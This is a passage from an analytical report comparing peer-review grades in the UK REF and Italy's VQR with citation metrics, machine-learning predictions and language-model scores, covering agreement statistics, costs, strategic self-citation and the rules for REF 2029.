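- median absolute difference = median of |predicted share − actual share|
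- median absolute percentage difference = median of |predicted share − actual share| / actual share

The difference in percentage points matters for reputation, and the percentage difference matters for funding. Institutional size inflates correlations of totals, but it cannot inflate agreement on either of these measures.

| Field | Correlation of shares | Median difference (percentage points) | Correlation of totals | Median percentage difference |
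|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.86 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Clinical Medicine | 0.86 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Public Health | 0.83 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 16% |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 23% |
| Sociology | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.86 | 26% |
| Economics and Econometrics | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Biological Sciences | 0.69 | 9.0 | 0.98 | 32% |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.39 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Computer Science and Informatics | 0.49 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 46% |
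| Law | 0.40 | 8.1 | 0.87 | 85% |

In physics, where the panel gave four stars to about 21% of outputs, a switch to citations would have changed the four-star share of half the departments by less than 3 percentage points. Traag and Waltman distrusted correlations of totals because they can hide large changes for individual departments. In biology the correlation was 0.98, the same as in physics, but half the departments would have gained or lost at least about a third of their four-star papers.

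Economics has the highest correlation of shares in the table, but its typical department would still have moved by 6 points. A correlation measures how well the departments fit any straight line, whereas the exchange rate assumes a line through zero, so that a department with no highly cited papers also has no four-star papers. Economics departments seem to lie close to a line that does not pass through zero.

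In sociology the correlation is very low, but the differences are smaller than in economics, probably because sociology departments had similar four-star shares, so even a poor prediction came close. We can check roughly how much citations contribute by comparing them with a rule that gives every department the average share for its field. If the correlation is r, the best straight-line prediction from citations has errors √(1 − r²) times as large as those of the rule. By this measure, citations reduce the error by about 49% in physics, 8% in mathematics and 4% in sociology.

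Comparing these figures with HEFCE's correlations for single papers from 2008 hints at where papers in the same department share errors. The correlation rises from 0.61 for papers to 0.86 for departments in physics, and from 0.68 to 0.86 in clinical medicine, but only from 0.29 to 0.39 in mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures. But mathematics departments submitted 132 papers on average, and averaging over that many should have raised the correlation much more if the errors were mostly random. Departments that specialise in different branches of mathematics, with different citation habits, would produce this pattern.

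The exchange rates also gave the metrics an advantage they would not have in practice. Traag and Waltman calculated the rates from the panels' own grades, so every field kept the number of four-star papers its panel had awarded. An agency that had abolished its panels would have to set the rates another way. The rates ranged from about 0.5 in physics to 1.7 in economics, and were much higher in the humanities.

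### A simulated second panel

To judge whether a change of 12% is large, we need to know how much the results would change if a second panel graded the same papers. Nobody had measured this for the REF. *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis* (Pride and Knoth, 2018) reports that HEFCE had destroyed the grades for individual papers so that nobody could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

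Traag and Waltman therefore simulated the second panel. In their model, each paper has a true value, and some departments tend to produce papers of higher value than others. Reviewers perceive the true value multiplied by a random error that averages 1, and give four stars if the result is above a threshold. Each of the 1,000 runs of the simulation draws true values consistent with each department's actual results, grades the papers again, and records how much the department's share of four-star papers changes.

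The answer depends heavily on the size of the reviewers' errors, which Traag and Waltman had to assume. On a logarithmic scale, they set the variance of the errors at 0.1 in one scenario and 1 in a second, and the variance of true values within a department at 1 in both. If two panels graded a department's papers independently, the correlation between their perceived values would be 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, in the first scenario and 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50, in the second.

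Even the second scenario looks optimistic compared with the Italian experiments, where kappa between two reviewers was about 0.25. The comparison is rough, because kappa and correlation are different measures and a REF panel may be more consistent than two reviewers working alone. The model also treats all errors as independent, so they mostly cancel in a large department. A real panel might favour one kind of physics and rate whole departments that do it more highly than another panel would. Real panels may therefore disagree more than the simulated ones, which would make the metrics look better by comparison.

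In many fields, the simulated second panel changed the typical department's number of four-star papers by 10% to 15%. The 12% difference for physics is about what a change of reviewers would cause in this model. The differences for clinical medicine and public health were larger than those between simulated panels, though Traag and Waltman still considered them relatively minor. They concluded that, on agreement alone, these three fields could consider switching to metrics.

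All three panels had citation data when they graded, so some of the agreement may come from reviewers following the citations. Traag and Waltman reply that if reviewers mostly repeat the metrics, it is questionable whether peer review is worth its cost. That would be a good reason to abandon such a panel, but it would not show whether citations agree with experts who judge the work independently.

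Medians also don't show the largest losses. If citations had determined the grades, Oxford's physicists would have had 22% fewer four-star papers than the panel gave them. At the average rates of the time, this would have cost them about £176,000 a year for every 100 four-star papers, even if all the downgraded papers had kept three stars. In simulations that assumed small reviewer errors, Oxford's number changed by between −14% and +9%, so the choice of reviewers probably doesn't explain the gap. Queen Mary University would also have lost 22%, but its simulated results ranged from −33% to +28%, so chance could explain its loss. Aberystwyth would have had 255% more four-star papers, presumably because it had very few to start with.

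Oxford's loss looks like a shared error. The panel may have been impressed by the name, or Oxford's physicists may work on good topics that few people cite. Oxford might have been better than other universities at choosing papers whose merit other physicists had not yet recognised. All of these explanations fit the figures, but only some count against the panel.

### Two reviewers for every Italian article

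In Italy, researchers could measure reviewer disagreement instead of simulating it, because two reviewers had independently scored each article in ANVUR's second experiment. In 2020, Traag and colleagues analysed the 4,560 articles from that experiment that came from universities and appeared in Web of Science, covering 78 universities. Both of Traag's co-authors, Malgarini and Sarlo, worked at ANVUR, which had long defended its use of metrics. The data are public, so others can check the calculations.

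Two reviewers had scored each article from 1 to 10 for originality, rigour and impact, giving a total between 3 and 30. Traag and colleagues randomly chose one of the two reviewers as reviewer 1. They averaged reviewer 1's scores for each university and research area, then tested how closely reviewer 2's scores and a prediction from a citation or journal indicator each matched that average.

This comparison is fairer than ANVUR's earlier one because the metrics and reviewer 2 have the same target. In ANVUR's comparison, the algorithm was tested against the merged grade of two reviewers, which was an easier target than the one each reviewer had.

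For single articles, the metrics and reviewer 2 each differed from reviewer 1 by a median of about 3 points. The differences were smaller for universities, as expected if many of the errors cancel, and in most areas the metrics still came about as close to reviewer 1 as reviewer 2 did. Journal indicators did about as well as citations.

Physics was the main exception, with a median difference of 1.0 point for reviewer 2 and 1.9 for citations, or 3.7% and 7.9% of a university's total. In agricultural and veterinary sciences, the difference was also slightly smaller for reviewers in points (0.9 against 1.3), but the percentages given for that area are lower for citations (4.0% against 5.4%).

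In the British study, which used simulated reviewers, physics was the field in which citations looked most like a second panel. In Italy, where two reviewers actually scored the work, citation scores in physics differed from one reviewer's score by about twice as much as the other reviewer's did. The two countries assess research differently, so the Italian figures do not refute the British ones, but they are a reason to be careful with conclusions that rest on simulated reviewers.

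Traag and colleagues concluded that metrics might be an alternative to peer review in some fields. In an earlier conference version (2018), which used correlations, Traag, Malgarini and colleagues concluded more modestly that the results supported combining metrics with peer review.

One reservation, which they raise themselves, is that most assessments use more than one reviewer per paper. Merging reviews raises the agreement between two sets of reviewers faster than it raises the agreement between reviewers and a metric. If single reviewers correlate at r with each other, two separate pairs of reviewers will correlate at

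2r / (1 + r).

A metric that is as good as one reviewer can still be clearly worse than two. In Italy's first experiment, the correlation for single articles was roughly 0.28 between reviewers and 0.27 between the algorithm and one reviewer. With these figures, two pairs of reviewers would correlate at 0.44, while the algorithm would correlate with a pair at only 0.34.

The sample's small size is another problem. Divided among 78 universities and 11 research areas, 4,560 articles come to only about five for each university in each area. Averaging over five articles still leaves large random errors, which can hide errors shared by a university's articles. Suppose that reviewer 2 has only random errors (c = 0), that the metric's errors have a correlation of 0.1 within a university, and that the two are equally accurate for single articles. By the formula above, the metric's typical error would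 be 18% larger than the reviewer's with five articles, but 2.4 times as large with 50. The full assessment had more than ten times as many articles as the sample, so equal performance in the sample does not imply equal performance in the full assessment.

Removing universities with fewer than five articles in an area did not change the results much, but this is a weak test, since many of the remaining universities would still have had few articles. In physics, which had one of the larger samples, the metric's shared errors may have begun to show. This can't be the whole explanation, because medicine had an even larger sample and no such gap.

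### Simpler indicators and the Italian algorithm

Pride and Knoth compared the REF's results with a much simpler indicator, each department's median number of citations. They found 145,415 REF papers, with almost 7 million citations, in Microsoft Academic Graph, a free database. They then correlated each department's median with the average grade of its outputs. The highest correlation was 0.80, in chemistry, with citations counted in December 2017. With citations counted at the time of the REF, it was 0.74.

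They used the median because a few highly cited papers can dominate a mean. In biology, the correlation with the average grade was 0.80 for median citations but only 0.19 for mean citations. A single paper with thousands of citations can put a department near the top of a ranking by mean citations, but reviewers can give that paper no more than four stars.

Pride and Knoth's predicted rankings were less impressive than their correlations. In chemistry, the predicted ranks of the 37 departments were wrong by an average of 5.5 places, and Bath's was 12 places too high. They thought that citations could reduce the burden of peer review, but advised against using them alone in fields where papers get few citations.

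*Running the REF on a rainy Sunday afternoon* (Harzing, 2017) proposed replacing the REF with citation counts. Harzing added up the citations to everything that 118 universities had published between 2008 and 2013. These totals had a correlation of 0.97 with a "power rating" that multiplies a university's REF quality by its staff numbers. Much of this correlation reflects size, because both measures are totals. A university's rank by citations differed from its rank by power rating by an average of 6.8 places.

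Harzing would reply that funding goes to whole universities, so totals are what matter. But raw citation totals also depend on which subjects a university teaches. The REF rating placed Warwick 14th and Birmingham 15th, while citations placed Warwick 21st and Birmingham 8th, mainly because Birmingham does more work in heavily cited sciences. Harzing then tried an index that adjusts for the number of authors, as a rough correction for field. This moved the London School of Economics from 18 places below Liverpool to 23 places above it, although the REF had ranked them next to each other. The correlation with the REF was 0.97 for both measures, so it could not show which one treated these universities fairly.

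*Have you Read This?* (Checchi, Ciolfi and colleagues, 2021) reports a more careful test, which applied the algorithm from Italy's 2011–2014 assessment to 139,468 journal articles from REF 2014. The algorithm adds an article's citation percentile to its journal's percentile multiplied by a weight. In physics, the weight was 0.4 for articles up to 2011 but 0.9 for those from 2013, which had had less time to be cited. The algorithm rates the top 10% of the world's articles by this sum as excellent, the next 20% as good, and so on through five classes. Checchi and colleagues treated these classes as equivalent to the REF's five grades and compared departments' averages under the two systems. Three of the five researchers worked at ANVUR, which also supported the project.

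The average correlation was 0.81 in the 18 fields where the algorithm could grade at least 75% of outputs, and 0.63 across all 36 fields. The table shows some of the results alongside those of the other two studies.

| Field | Top 10% share and four-star share (Traag and Waltman) | Median citations and average grade (Pride and Knoth) | Italian algorithm and average grade (Checchi and colleagues) |
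|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Clinical Medicine | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Public Health | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Economics and Econometrics | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Computer Science and Informatics | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mechanical and related engineering | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.39 | – | 0.78 |
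| Civil Engineering | 0.28 | – | 0.83 |

The correlations for mathematics and civil engineering are much higher with the Italian algorithm than with Traag and Waltman's measure. Some of the difference may come from comparing average grades instead of four-star shares. The journal indicator may also raise the correlations, either because it contains information about quality where citations are sparse or because the journals' names influenced the panels. Checchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these explains the agreement, but say that "to some extent, it does not matter" if the aim is to allocate the same money more cheaply. The explanation would still matter if universities then started to publish with the algorithm in mind.

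They found that departments with a colleague on the panel did not get higher average grades from the panel than from the algorithm. If anything, the panel's grades were slightly lower. Panel members don't seem to have favoured their own departments, at least not in a way the algorithm would have corrected.

They found a correlation of 0.9997 between the funding universities received and what they would have received if the algorithm had graded the outputs. This is partly because the calculation left the scores for impact and environment unchanged, and because totals correlate highly anyway. In music, drama and dance, for example, the algorithm could grade less than 17% of outputs and its average grades correlated with the panel's at only 0.14, yet the correlation for funding was still 0.91.

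### Which papers to count, and the cost

An analysis by Elsevier, which Traag and Waltman discuss, found much lower correlations for REF 2014: about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine and 0.5 in public health. They think the most likely reason is that Elsevier counted everything a university had published, not just what it had submitted. Italy's first exercise had shown a similar gap: citations agreed with the referees' judgements much better for the submitted papers than for universities' whole output.

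This is a problem for those who want metrics because they are cheap. REF 2014 cost an estimated £246 million, of which panel members' time accounted for £19 million and universities' preparations, including choosing what to submit, for £212 million. Replacing the panels with citations would therefore save less than a tenth of the cost if universities still chose their best papers. Counting all publications, as Harzing suggests, could save far more, but the Elsevier figures suggest that departments' average results would then match the REF's much less closely.

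Traag and Waltman did not recommend replacing peer review, even in physics, mainly because researchers might pursue citations instead of good research once funding depended on citations. The evidence on this is less settled than *The Metric Tide* suggested. Its best example was Butler's finding that Australian researchers published more low-impact papers after funding came to depend on the number of publications. Traag and colleagues point out that van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström re-examined the case in 2017 and found that impact had improved. They also mention a 2019 study by Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, which suggested that Italian authors had begun to cite each other more to improve their results. Traag and colleagues think it is hard to show that a funding policy caused any such change.

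### Systems that mix the two methods

Baccini and colleagues replied that the argument about institutions does not apply to Italy. Traag and Waltman asked whether an assessment based entirely on metrics would give the same results as one based entirely on review, but the VQR added scores from both methods together. Baccini and colleagues concluded that the methods therefore have to agree on individual articles, and cited Traag and Waltman's own view that metrics should generally not replace review at that level.

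This requirement is slightly stricter than a mixed system needs, because random disagreements mostly cancel out in a large department's result. Baccini and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the errors may offset each other if both methods are spread evenly across departments. In Italy the methods were spread unevenly, and reviewers gave lower scores on average than the algorithm did.

Institution-level studies by Traag and others do not test for the bias that comes from mixing methods, because they grade all of a university's papers by the same method before comparing the results. Such a study could find that the methods rank universities identically and still miss this bias. Submitting more papers does not reduce the bias, because the error is shared across papers.

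Baccini and colleagues, like Traag and colleagues, find that two reviewers disagree with each other about as much as reviewers disagree with metrics. Traag and colleagues infer that replacing reviewers with metrics might change results no more than replacing them with other reviewers, while Baccini and colleagues infer that an agency should be extremely cautious about combining scores from two methods that agree so weakly. Both can be right, because an agency that uses only one method, whichever it chooses, avoids the bias from mixing. But no agency can use metrics throughout while books and many humanities articles are missing from the databases, so a country that adopts metrics for the sciences will still have to decide how to compare scores in physics with scores in history.

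## The 2021 REF, the second metrics review and the rules now in force

In March 2022, British researchers got a second chance to compare indicators with the grades of individual papers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that had taken over HEFCE's research funding, gave a team at the University of Wolverhampton the provisional REF 2021 grades of 148,977 journal articles. The team included Kayvan Kousha and Mike Thelwall, who had been a member of the *Metric Tide* group. UKRI required the team to delete the grades afterwards, so outsiders can't check these results, just as they couldn't check HEFCE's.

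The 2021 data covered a wider range of work. In 2014 universities could leave researchers out, and normally submitted four outputs for each person they entered. In 2021 they had to include all their active researchers and submit an average of 2.5 outputs per person. They probably submitted more weak papers as a result, which should make a link between citations and quality easier to see.

### Citations and journals in REF 2021

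The Wolverhampton team used a field-normalised score based on logarithms. For an article with c citations,

score = ln(1 + c) / average of ln(1 + c) for the same field and year.

If the average logarithm in a field is 2, an article with 20 citations scores 1.5 and one with 2,000 scores 3.8. A few highly cited papers therefore cannot dominate an average the way they did when Pride and Knoth used mean citations in biology.

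*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared this score with the grades of 87,739 articles. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields, including philosophy, but ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.5. If both measures follow a bell curve, they order one pair of articles in three differently at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.1, they order nearly half of all pairs differently, which is close to the half expected by chance.

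HEFCE's highest correlation was 0.68, in clinical medicine, but its results by field came only from the oldest papers. The 2021 data included articles with only two or three years of citations, so the lower maximum doesn't mean that citations had become a worse guide.

Thelwall and colleagues also looked for a citation count above which every article was excellent, but no field had one. A funder therefore could not save reviewers' time by automatically giving the most cited papers four stars without accepting some mistakes.

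Journals' average citation scores agreed with peer review no better. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (2022), by the same team, reports correlations between these scores and article grades of 0.11 to 0.43 across 27 broad fields. Among 94 narrower fields, the highest was 0.54, for infectious diseases. None came near the 0.75 that HEFCE had found for economics, though HEFCE had used a small sample and a different indicator, SJR, which takes journals' prestige into account. Economists may agree about which journals are prestigious but not regard the most cited journals as the most prestigious.

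Online attention followed grades more closely than it had in 2014. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022) found that grades had correlations above 0.5 with the number of Mendeley users who had saved an article in three fields, and above 0.3 with tweets in eight fields. Citations still followed grades more closely overall. The study left out articles with no record in Altmetric.com, a database that counts online mentions, because some of them may still have been mentioned. The results therefore provide little evidence about work that attracts no attention online.

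### Predicting grades by machine learning

The funding bodies had supplied the grades mainly to find out whether a computer could learn to grade articles from the panels' decisions. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) describe the attempt in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* Their system, finished just as chat-based language models were arriving, used an older kind of machine learning. It looked for statistical patterns in bibliographic records and could not follow an argument.

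They began with about 85,000 articles published from 2014 to 2018 that had a usable abstract. Few articles had very low grades, so they merged all grades below three stars into one class, leaving three classes to predict. They represented each article by up to 1,000 inputs, such as its citations, its journal's citation rate, the number of authors, and words from the title and abstract.

Within each field, the computer trained on half of the articles, using both the inputs and the panel's grades. It then predicted the grades of the other half from the inputs alone. Random forests were among the best of the 32 algorithms tested. A random forest builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about an article, from different random samples of the training data. It then assigns the grade that its trees predict most often.

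In the best field, 72% of predictions matched the panel's grades. As with HEFCE's citation rule, that figure needs a baseline, which here is the accuracy of giving every article the field's most common grade. Thelwall and colleagues put the best result at 42% above the baseline. This could mean that the system made 42% more correct predictions than the baseline, or that it closed 42% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. It can't mean 42 percentage points, because the baseline would then be 30%, and the most common of three grades must cover at least a third of articles. On either of the possible readings, the baseline was just over 50%, and the system matched the panel on about 20 more articles in every hundred.

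That gain was confined to the medical and physical sciences and economics. In mathematics, engineering, the arts and humanities, and the rest of the social sciences, accuracy was much closer to the baseline and sometimes no better than it. Citations alone had done badly in largely the same fields in 2014, so adding hundreds of other inputs did not solve the problem.

The team could raise accuracy in two ways. It could keep only the predictions that the system rated as likely to be right and leave the other articles to the panel. The team could also use active learning, in which experts grade a small batch of articles, the computer trains on them and predicts grades for the rest, and the experts then grade the articles with the least certain predictions. This cycle repeats until the remaining predictions seem accurate enough. Both methods greatly reduced the number of articles the computer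 could grade, and therefore the time it could save.

As a rough estimate, if the panel graded half of each department's articles and the computer graded the other half with 72% accuracy, a department with 20 articles would have about 2.8 wrong grades. If mistakes were independent and equally likely to be one grade too high or one too low, the department's typical net error would be √2.8, or about 1.7 grades, equivalent to moving 8% of its articles by one grade. For a department with 500 articles, it would be about 8.4 grades, equivalent to moving fewer than 2% by one grade.

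Only large departments could tolerate the computer's scoring errors. Thelwall made the same point to *Nature* in December 2022, adding that such a system would need to be right about 95% of the time. Even large departments would be at risk if the computer consistently undervalued their work.

Thelwall and colleagues discussed their provisional results with REF panel members in focus groups, and advised against using the system to grade outputs in the next exercise. Accuracy was only part of the problem. Because journal citation rates were among the inputs, universities would have had a new reason to push researchers towards highly cited journals. They might also have learned which words in an abstract went with high grades. A panel member who reads the whole paper can discount a boastful abstract, but the system was trained on articles written before anyone had a reason to tailor them to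 it.

### The second metrics review

The machine-learning project was part of the Future Research Assessment Programme, through which the four funding bodies redesigned the REF from 2021. They also commissioned *Harnessing the Metric Tide* (Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon, 2022) to revisit the 2015 findings of *The Metric Tide* and consider how research management and assessment should use indicators. The review was quick, and according to a commentary on edCentral it relied on a few expert panels, a literature review and advice from specialists abroad.

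Curry and colleagues kept the 2015 review's main conclusion and advised the funders to avoid an all-metric REF. The agreement between the two reviews is less impressive because two of the group had worked on the first, Wilsdon as chair and Curry as a member. They wrote independently of the funders, however, and intended *Harnessing the Metric Tide* as advice to the programme rather than a forecast of its decisions.

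Better databases had weakened some of the practical objections to metrics since 2009, so the case against metrics now relied more on the argument that numbers cannot represent what experts value. In an article for Wonkhe, Gadd and colleagues contrasted research with football, where everyone accepts that goals decide the result. They argued that research and its effects on society "resist simple quantification".

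But the REF already quantifies research. Its panels give a book or a clinical trial one of five grades, and a formula uses the grades to allocate funding. Gadd and colleagues can therefore claim only that an expert can weigh considerations that a citation count leaves out before choosing a grade. The 2021 correlations fit this claim, but they would look much the same if the experts had simply graded inconsistently.

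In a later article, Curry and colleagues asked for assessments with clear purposes, transparent methods and competent assessors. These requirements do not rule out indicators, and transparency is arguably a reason to use them, as the University of Southampton had told the first review.

### Who pays, and what metrics would save

Cost is still the main argument for metrics. Technopolis, a consultancy that evaluated REF 2021 for the funding bodies, estimated the total cost of the exercise at £471 million, compared with £246 million for REF 2014. Some of the rise reflects inflation and the larger size of the exercise, which covered 76,132 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 52,000. Universities bore most of the cost both times, largely through the time of academics and administrators.

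The results of REF 2021 determine funding for eight years, until those of REF 2029 replace them in 2030–31. The exercise cost £471 million, roughly 3% of the money it helps to distribute over that period, which is about £2 billion a year. That isn't obviously too much to spend on public accountability, although the same money could fund a good deal of research.

Metrics would save much less than the headline figure. Most of the cost of REF 2014 came from universities' preparations, and Pride and Knoth report that most of that preparation cost went on outputs. If an algorithm replaced the panels, universities would probably spend as much effort finding papers it would score highly.

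The next exercise is unlikely to be much cheaper. Universities will submit 2.5 outputs for each full-time-equivalent researcher, but no individual has to contribute any. A department can therefore choose from everything its staff have published, and will have to read more papers to choose well. The final rules and panel criteria are about 531 pages long. In *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, the research consultant Roberts (2026) thinks they are a sincere attempt to reduce the burden, but that any reduction may be marginal.

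A better argument for metrics is that the panels have little time. According to Pride and Knoth, the 2014 physics panel had 20 members and about 6,400 outputs to grade. If two members read each output, every member had about 640 to read within a year. Pride and Knoth quote a critic who thought it "blindingly obvious" that this would not be thorough review of the kind journals arrange. In physics, the alternative to a citation count may be two quick readings by experts who can't be specialists in everything they grade.

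*Like-for-like bibliometric substitutes for peer review* (2019) adds that experts can grade only a sample, so the REF misses some of a university's best work, and that "world-leading" has no reference point outside Britain. Citation percentiles cover everything in the database and allow comparisons with other countries. The paper proposes an index, called ep, that makes a percentile measure as strict as the funder wants. If a university has P papers, the number in the world's top x% by citations is estimated as

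P × ep^(2 − log₁₀ x).

A university with ep = 0.1 matches the world average, with 10% of its papers in the top 10% and 1% in the top 1%. With ep = 0.2, the shares are 20% and 4%, and 0.8% of its papers are in the top 0.1%. Its share is therefore twice the world average in the top 10% and eight times the average in the top 0.1%.

The index could help account for the ratio of highly cited to four-star papers, which varied widely by field in Traag and Waltman's study. A funder could use a narrower percentile in physics and a wider one in economics. But someone would still have to set each field's percentile, and the obvious candidates are the panels the funder wants to replace.

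A funder could reasonably decide that the money saved by replacing peer review with citations was worth the errors in physics, clinical medicine and public health, where citations came closest to the panels' results for departments. That reasoning holds only if citations would remain as reliable once they determined funding as they were when they hardly affected it.

### What Italian researchers did when citations counted

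Some of the best evidence on that assumption comes from Italy. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich measured "inwardness", the share of citations to a country's papers that come from the same country, across the G10, a group of large developed economies, from 2000 to 2016. After a 2010 law reformed Italian universities and gave citation indicators a role in evaluation and promotion, Italy's inwardness rose much more than that of comparable countries. Baccini and his colleagues think many Italian researchers had begun to cite themselves and each other strategically.

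A national average can rise even if no one is trying to inflate citations. If a country publishes more papers, there are more domestic authors to cite its work, and papers written with foreign partners also complicate the count. Evidence on individuals is more convincing. In *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (2019), Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. After the new rules tied promotion to citations, self-citations rose strongly among assistant and associate professors and among researchers with relatively few citations, who had the most to gain. A general change in citation habits would not easily explain why the rise was concentrated in these groups.

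Both studies are poor evidence about the VQR because promotion rules came from the same reform, and a young researcher has a much stronger reason to care about promotion than about the department's score. A REF based on citations would affect most researchers less directly than promotion rules do, though many universities would probably pass the pressure on to them.

The effect on funding also depends on who takes part. If every Italian physicist gained 10% more citations by citing colleagues, the ranking of Italian physics departments would hardly change. But the first two VQR rounds compared Italian articles with articles worldwide, so the same behaviour would have lifted more Italian articles into the top classes, and the country could have appeared to improve without doing better research. Physics would also have gained on fields whose researchers did not do the same.

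Peer review also creates incentives, and nobody has measured how they compare with those created by metrics. The Italian studies show that researchers can alter citations quickly and with almost no effort. It is harder for them to persuade two reviewers they don't know that a weak paper is world-leading.

### The British and Italian rules in late 2026

Britain has kept its panels for REF 2029, which the final guidance, dated 11 November 2026, calls "a process of expert review". Universities must submit by noon on 24 November 2028. The panels will assess the work during 2029, and the funding bodies will publish the results that December.

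Panels will still see citation data in fields where it suits the research. The January 2026 version of the REF 2029 output rules had let the panels decide whether to use it. Under the final criteria, as Roberts summarises them, the medical and life sciences will use citation data differently from the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics. As in 2014, only one social science panel will use it, and the arts and humanities panels won't.

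According to the REF 2029 announcement, the panels' new shared definitions of the grades do not change the quality expected at each level, so any differences in strictness between fields may continue.

The British rules allow AI in the assessment only for internal administration and require people to judge quality. Italy has gone further. ANVUR's *VQR 2020-2024* (2024), a set of slides for evaluators, warns panel members and outside reviewers that sharing content with generative AI tools, or using them to write assessments, breaks their contract and the agency's code of ethics. The tools listed include ChatGPT and the translation tool DeepL.

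Italy has also dropped the algorithm that graded articles in the first two VQR rounds. ANVUR's call for the latest round, *Bando Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca 2020-2024* (2023), requires reviewers to grade everything. In the sciences they use informed peer review, with access to several international citation indices, while in the humanities and similar fields they work without indicators. Each panel sets the details, and the civil engineering panel's criteria, GEV8b's *VQR 2020 2024 Modalita valutazione GEV 08b* (2025), include a section on the bibliometric measures.

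The current rules remove the worst feature of the old system, in which an article's score could depend on whether the algorithm or a reviewer had graded it. Comparisons between fields remain doubtful because only some reviewers see indicators. The new grades will also be of limited use for studying agreement between peer review and indicators in the sciences, where every reviewer sees the indicators.

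Pievatolo (2024), in *La VQR e la riforma europea della valutazione*, doubts that much has changed. ANVUR has joined a European coalition for reforming research assessment and promised to use bibliometrics as a complement to expert judgment. Pievatolo argues that a state agency grading research on this scale can't avoid relying on bibliometrics, partly because statistics help to hide the authoritarian nature of the exercise. This claim about motive is hard to test, and moving from an algorithm to reviewers is a substantial concession. But reviewers who have many papers to grade and a citation percentile beside each one may well just follow the percentile.

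British officials are already discussing what should follow REF 2029. Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* that Christopher Smith, the incoming head of Research England, which manages the REF, calls future evaluation a "critical priority". Smith also thinks it would be a disaster if that debate undermined the current exercise. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) quotes Catriona Firth, a senior official at Research England, as saying that with so much money at stake the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI. Firth promised that the funders would test any radical change first.

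The government's metascience unit, which studies how science works, is preparing candidate indicators for such tests. Its co-head, Ben Steyn, wants AI-based indicators of novelty, rigour and impact to form a validated "basket of indicators", according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). Researchers will need the grades of individual papers to compare these indicators with expert judgment. The panels will produce new grades in 2029, and the funding bodies could decide now to keep them.

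## Language models as graders of published research

The Wolverhampton team had to train its machine-learning system on panel grades before the system could predict others. A large language model, a program trained on an enormous number of documents to produce text, can attempt the task without being given any grades. The user gives it the REF's published criteria and an article, and asks for a score. Mike Thelwall, who worked on the Wolverhampton project, has written or co-written most of the research on this approach.

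### How a model produces a score

Thelwall usually instructs the model with the REF's guidance to its panels, almost word for word, and adds an opening sentence telling the model that it is an academic expert. The request is "Score this article", followed by the title and abstract or the full text.

The model's output is several paragraphs of assessment that nearly always contain a score. The same request can produce a 3 one time and a 4 the next, so researchers repeat it, usually five or thirty times, and average the scores. Repeating the request in effect estimates the probability the model assigns to each possible score. If 70% of runs produce a 3 and 30% produce a 4, the average is 3.3. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tried to read these probabilities directly instead of repeating the request.

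Language models score most articles near three stars and hardly ever give one star, so a score of 3.3 could be among the best in a field or quite ordinary. Thelwall therefore uses only the order of the articles and reports rank correlations. Agreement on the grades themselves can be very poor. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that Wu and colleagues tested language models on 15,000 biomedical articles and found a kappa of only 0.059.

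### Agreement with expert grades

Thelwall's first test, *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?* (2024), used 51 of his own articles, which he had graded himself. The average correlation between his grades and a single run of ChatGPT-4 was 0.28, but it rose to 0.51 when he averaged 15 runs. He then compared different inputs and newer models in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (2024). The title and abstract worked better than the full text, with a correlation of about 0.66. However, one author's opinion of his own work is a weak standard for testing the models.

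Because the REF publishes no grades for single articles, Thelwall and his colleagues gave every article in their larger studies the average grade of the department that submitted it. In most of this research, then, the "expert grade" is not a judgment of the article at all. If departments' model scores differ only because their grades differ, then

correlation with the department average = correlation with the article's own grade × √B,

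where B is the share of the variation in grades that lies between departments. If B is 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.22. Low figures may therefore hide fairly good agreement.

The formula also limits how high the observed correlation can be, because no true correlation can exceed 1. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, tested up to 200 articles in each REF field and found a correlation of 0.78 in psychology. For this correlation to reflect quality alone, differences between departments would have to account for at least 61% of the variation in the sample's grades. Either the few departments sampled differed greatly in quality, or ChatGPT's scores also reflected something else that differed between departments, such as topic.

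The largest study, Thelwall's (2025) *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations*, covered 107,212 articles from REF 2021. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated positively with department averages in 33 of the 34 fields, and the correlation was statistically significant in 31. In most fields, ChatGPT-4o did only marginally better than the smaller ChatGPT-4o mini.

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' actual grades, rather than a substitute, for 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article in preparation for the REF. All three models tested agreed moderately with the grades. This is better evidence about single articles than the large studies provide, but it comes from one school, which had asked staff only for their best work.

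| Study | Model | Articles | Source of grades | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall's first test | ChatGPT-4 | 51, by one author | The author | 0.51 |
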